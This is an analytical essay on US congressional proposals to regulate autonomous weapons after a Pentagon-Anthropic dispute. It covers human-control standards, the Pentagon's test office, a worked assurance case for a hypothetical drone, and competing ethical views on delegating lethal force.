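Congress took up the subject after a public dispute in February 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The company's main argument about weapons was that current models were not reliable enough, and better evidence could in principle remove that objection. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the dispute to the Senate Armed Services Committee's first attempt to regulate fully autonomous weapons.

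Senator Mark Kelly's bill in the U.S. Senate, S. 4682, is among the most detailed of several that followed. It would require "ultimate human responsibility", which means that a commander or operator can understand the weapon, supervise it, and intervene in or end its use of force. The weapon would have to give operators enough information about its status and reasoning, and record how it selected targets and what the operator did. The bill would also let crews report unreliable weapons or bad interfaces without fear of reprisal.

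Before certain weapons could be fielded, an independent team would have to try to defeat them with jamming, spoofing and other manipulation, and the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation would then have to certify them. A significant software update would require retesting.

The certification rule has a gap because it covers weapons "capable of independently selecting and engaging targets without human supervision". The maker of a supervised drone might argue that its product is exempt, even if the drone could also select and engage targets unsupervised. The qualifying phrases that weaken the bill's rule on manual control also apply to its rules on supervision and intervention.

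The incident repository is the bill's best idea. Reports would include cases in which a weapon selected a target against the commander's intent, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed". That wording covers cases in which a human vetoed the attack, so analysts could start to estimate the override rate in real operations.

*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Kelly also got a provision into the annual defence bill. The committee finished its draft on 10 June and reported it as *S. 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026). *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) explains that the draft used large parts of Kelly's bill but mostly followed one by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

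| | Directive 3000.09, in force | Kelly's bill | Senate committee's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for the human role | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Ultimate human responsibility | Both |
| Means to intervene or terminate | A general principle that people can deactivate AI that misbehaves | Yes, with qualifications | Yes |
| Records of target selection | Technology must be auditable | Yes | Yes |
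| Incident repository | No | Yes | Yes |
| Check before fielding | Three senior officials, with exemptions | Certification by the test director | The existing review, with testing criteria in law |

The committee's draft also bans AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Otherwise it largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Coons-Reed bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), pairs that goal with "continuous and rigorous human oversight". Read literally, "continuous" oversight would rule out any attack after a drone loses its link, which is hard to reconcile with maximising autonomy in a war where jamming is common. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, find that the Senate's efforts leave important gaps in protecting civilians.

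On 8 December the House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the FY2027 NDAA, which was 4,110 pages long and not yet law. Smith (2026) reported in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the House and Senate seemed to be taking different approaches, because the Senate wanted to combine the bill with other legislation.

The research and testing title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on deputy directors for the operational test office, a test and evaluation repository, regional test hubs and an alternative testing pathway for some programmes. None of its section headings mentions human judgment over force or an incident repository. These headings alone don't establish whether negotiators dropped the Senate committee's rules on human control, because such rules could appear elsewhere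 in the text. The House Armed Services Committee, for example, had put its own provision on autonomous systems, section 1513, in a different part of its earlier draft.

### A smaller test office

All these proposals would give more work to the director of operational test and evaluation, whose office checks weapons independently of the people buying them. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered its staff cut by about half, to 46.

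If an office could review 30 weapons a year and each review costs the same, after a two-thirds cut it could review ten, or review all 30 less thoroughly.

A cursory review still produces a certificate, so outsiders would have trouble telling it from a thorough one. Congress sets the actual budget and can refuse the cut.

### "Appropriate judgment" and "meaningful control"

A test director also needs to know what to certify, but "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings.

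Campaigners and many governments prefer "meaningful human control" to a standard based on human judgment. Both terms are loosely defined, but control suggests that somebody can still affect the attack while it is happening, whereas a commander can exercise judgment hours beforehand by choosing an area, a time and a type of target. A munition that flies beyond radio range can therefore meet the judgment standard without meeting the control standard.

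The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean live supervision or limits set in advance.

A UN group of government experts was still working on a draft text in 2025. The draft called for human judgment and control suited to the context. The UN had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026, but Just Security reported in July that the talks had not met their main goals, partly because states could not agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

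None of these phrases gives a tester anything to measure. An assurance case is meant to turn them into claims that do, such as "The operator can stop 95% of attacks up to three seconds before impact."

### An assurance case for one drone

British military safety rules have long required a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

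A hypothetical drone hunts rocket launchers in a desert area ten kilometres square for one hour after launch. It attacks 30 seconds after proposing a target unless the operator vetoes the attack. The commander will accept at most one wrong attack per 1,000 proposals.

A wrong attack happens when the software proposes a wrong target and the operator either misses the mistake or sends a veto that fails:

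wrong attacks = wrong proposals × (share missed + share caught × share of vetoes that fail)

If the drone makes ten wrong proposals per 1,000 and the operator catches 60% of them, as before, and 5% of vetoes fail, then 10 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05), or 4.3, wrong proposals per 1,000 are carried out, and the drone fails. A perfect data link would only lower the figure to 4. Cutting the wrong proposals from ten to two would lower it to about 0.9, and the drone would pass.

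The developer therefore has to support the following claims.

| Claim | Main evidence | Amount needed |
|---|---|---|
| At most 2 proposals in 1,000 are wrong | Simulation to find weak spots, then unarmed flights over similar desert | About 2,050 proposals, none wrong |
| Operators catch at least 60% of wrong proposals | Trials with ordinary crews and unannounced faults | At least 71 of 100 crews catch one |
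| At least 95% of vetoes work | Live flights with inert weapons, under jamming | About 80 vetoes, no failures |
| The drone attacks only inside its area and hour | Analysis of the onboard monitor, then flights without satellite navigation | Depends on the design |
| The other claims hold once the enemy adapts | An opposing team, then staged release | Never complete |

The first three amounts are larger than the rule of three gives because they support three claims. Testing each claim at 95% confidence could leave up to a 15% chance of accepting at least one that is false. Dividing a 5% chance of error among the three claims raises the 3 in the rule to about 4.1.

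Unarmed flights are a good way to test the first claim. The software proposes targets as it would on a real mission, the aircraft cannot attack them, and reviewers can later check what each one was. At ten proposals a day, collecting 2,050 would take nearly seven months.

The second claim is the hardest to support. If only two proposals in 1,000 are wrong, a crew will see about 500 proposals for each mistake. At 30 seconds per proposal, that takes more than four hours, and the developer needs 100 crews. Adding mistakes would speed up the trial but probably inflate the catch rate, because people miss a larger share of mistakes when mistakes are rare (the low-prevalence effect).

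The claims also affect one another. As the software improves, operators see fewer mistakes and probably catch a smaller share of them. If the catch rate fell from 60% to 30%, two wrong proposals per 1,000 would lead to about 1.4 wrong attacks, and the drone would fail again. A developer who proved the first claim with the new software and the second with the old would miss this. An assurance case is useful largely because whoever writes it must combine both results in one calculation.

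The last step is staged release, in which the drone might need the operator's consent for every attack during the first few months. It could then operate under veto in a small part of the area, and later in all of it. Any wrong attack would send it back a stage, under criteria that officials had written beforehand. Staged release provides the only evidence from operations against a real enemy, but not much of it. Early release can reveal unexpected problems, but it cannot confirm that the drone meets the standard, because even a hundred attacks under veto with no mistakes would leave an upper bound of 3% on the rate of wrong attacks, which is 30 times the commander's limit.

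An assurance case can also be well organised but wrong. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe. The usual remedy is to have someone independent look for flaws in the argument, which is the test office's job.

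### Three positions on delegation

Suppose the developer supports every claim in the table. People still disagree about whether the drone should attack without anyone's consent.

**Staged testing can justify delegation within tight limits.** Militaries already trust people and missiles on the basis of their records, and few soldiers have faced as many measured trials as this drone. Tight limits also make the evidence better, because testers can survey one stretch of desert over one hour but cannot list every scene a drone might meet in a war. If the results there are good, refusing to use them means preferring an operator whose error rate nobody has measured. Strict supporters of this view would reject most weapons on offer today, and would not extend the desert result to the next valley without new tests.

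**Force against people needs human consent, whatever the test results.** In this view, a low error rate does not remove the need for a person to decide. Courts do not convict a defendant because a program with an excellent record predicts guilt; someone has to consider the case and answer for the decision. A soldier can also stop being a lawful target at any moment, by surrendering or by being too badly wounded to fight. A person who must consent can notice this, hesitate and refuse. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, called in 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

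**Insisting on human control can lead to avoidable deaths.** Frightened, tired and angry people make terrible mistakes with weapons, as the crew of the Vincennes did. A machine has no fear of dying, so it can wait for a better look. If it would hit fewer civilians than the soldiers now doing the job, then more civilians will be hit each year that a human decision is required, though no inquiry will name them.

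### Where they part

The first and third positions disagree mainly about who bears the burden of proof. Under the first, the machine is held back until its record is good enough. Under the third, the deaths that happen during the wait count against holding it back. Evidence can narrow this disagreement if it compares the machine alone with the machine and operator together. Suppose crews working alone make 20 wrong attacks per 1,000, the software alone makes ten, and the software with an operator's veto makes four. The software does better than the crews, but removing the operator would still raise the number of wrong attacks from four to ten. Supporting the third position requires cases in which the machine does better alone than with an operator.

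Such cases probably exist in missile defence. The operator in the earlier example prevented six wrong attacks per 1,000 and blocked about 50 right ones, so the veto is worth having only if a wrong attack does more than about eight times as much harm as a blocked one. That is almost certainly true for a circling munition, which can try again, but when a ship is under fire, a blocked shot may lead to the death of the whole crew. Even there, it is useful for an operator to be able to shut the system down. Kelly's bill reflects this by protecting weapons that intercept incoming threats under human supervision.

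The second position differs in that part of it does not depend on evidence. Someone who thinks that a person must decide on every killing will not change their mind because of a lower error rate. But the position also relies on factual claims that testers can check. If records showed that operators approved 999 of every 1,000 proposed attacks within two seconds, requiring their consent would protect very little, and defenders of the position would have to insist on more time and information or admit that approval was a formality. The distinction between people and objects is also less clear than it sounds, since a rocket launcher usually has a crew.

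Test results could weaken the second position's practical case if they showed that software recognised surrender and injury more reliably than soldiers do. That evidence would be very hard to get. Testers can film actors surrendering, but actors make their surrender clear, while a real soldier might be injured and partly hidden by smoke or a wall. Nobody could validate a simulator for such scenes without live data. For now, someone who cares only about error rates has good reason to require human consent before a weapon attacks people, while allowing the desert drone some autonomy against launchers with no one near them if tests support it.
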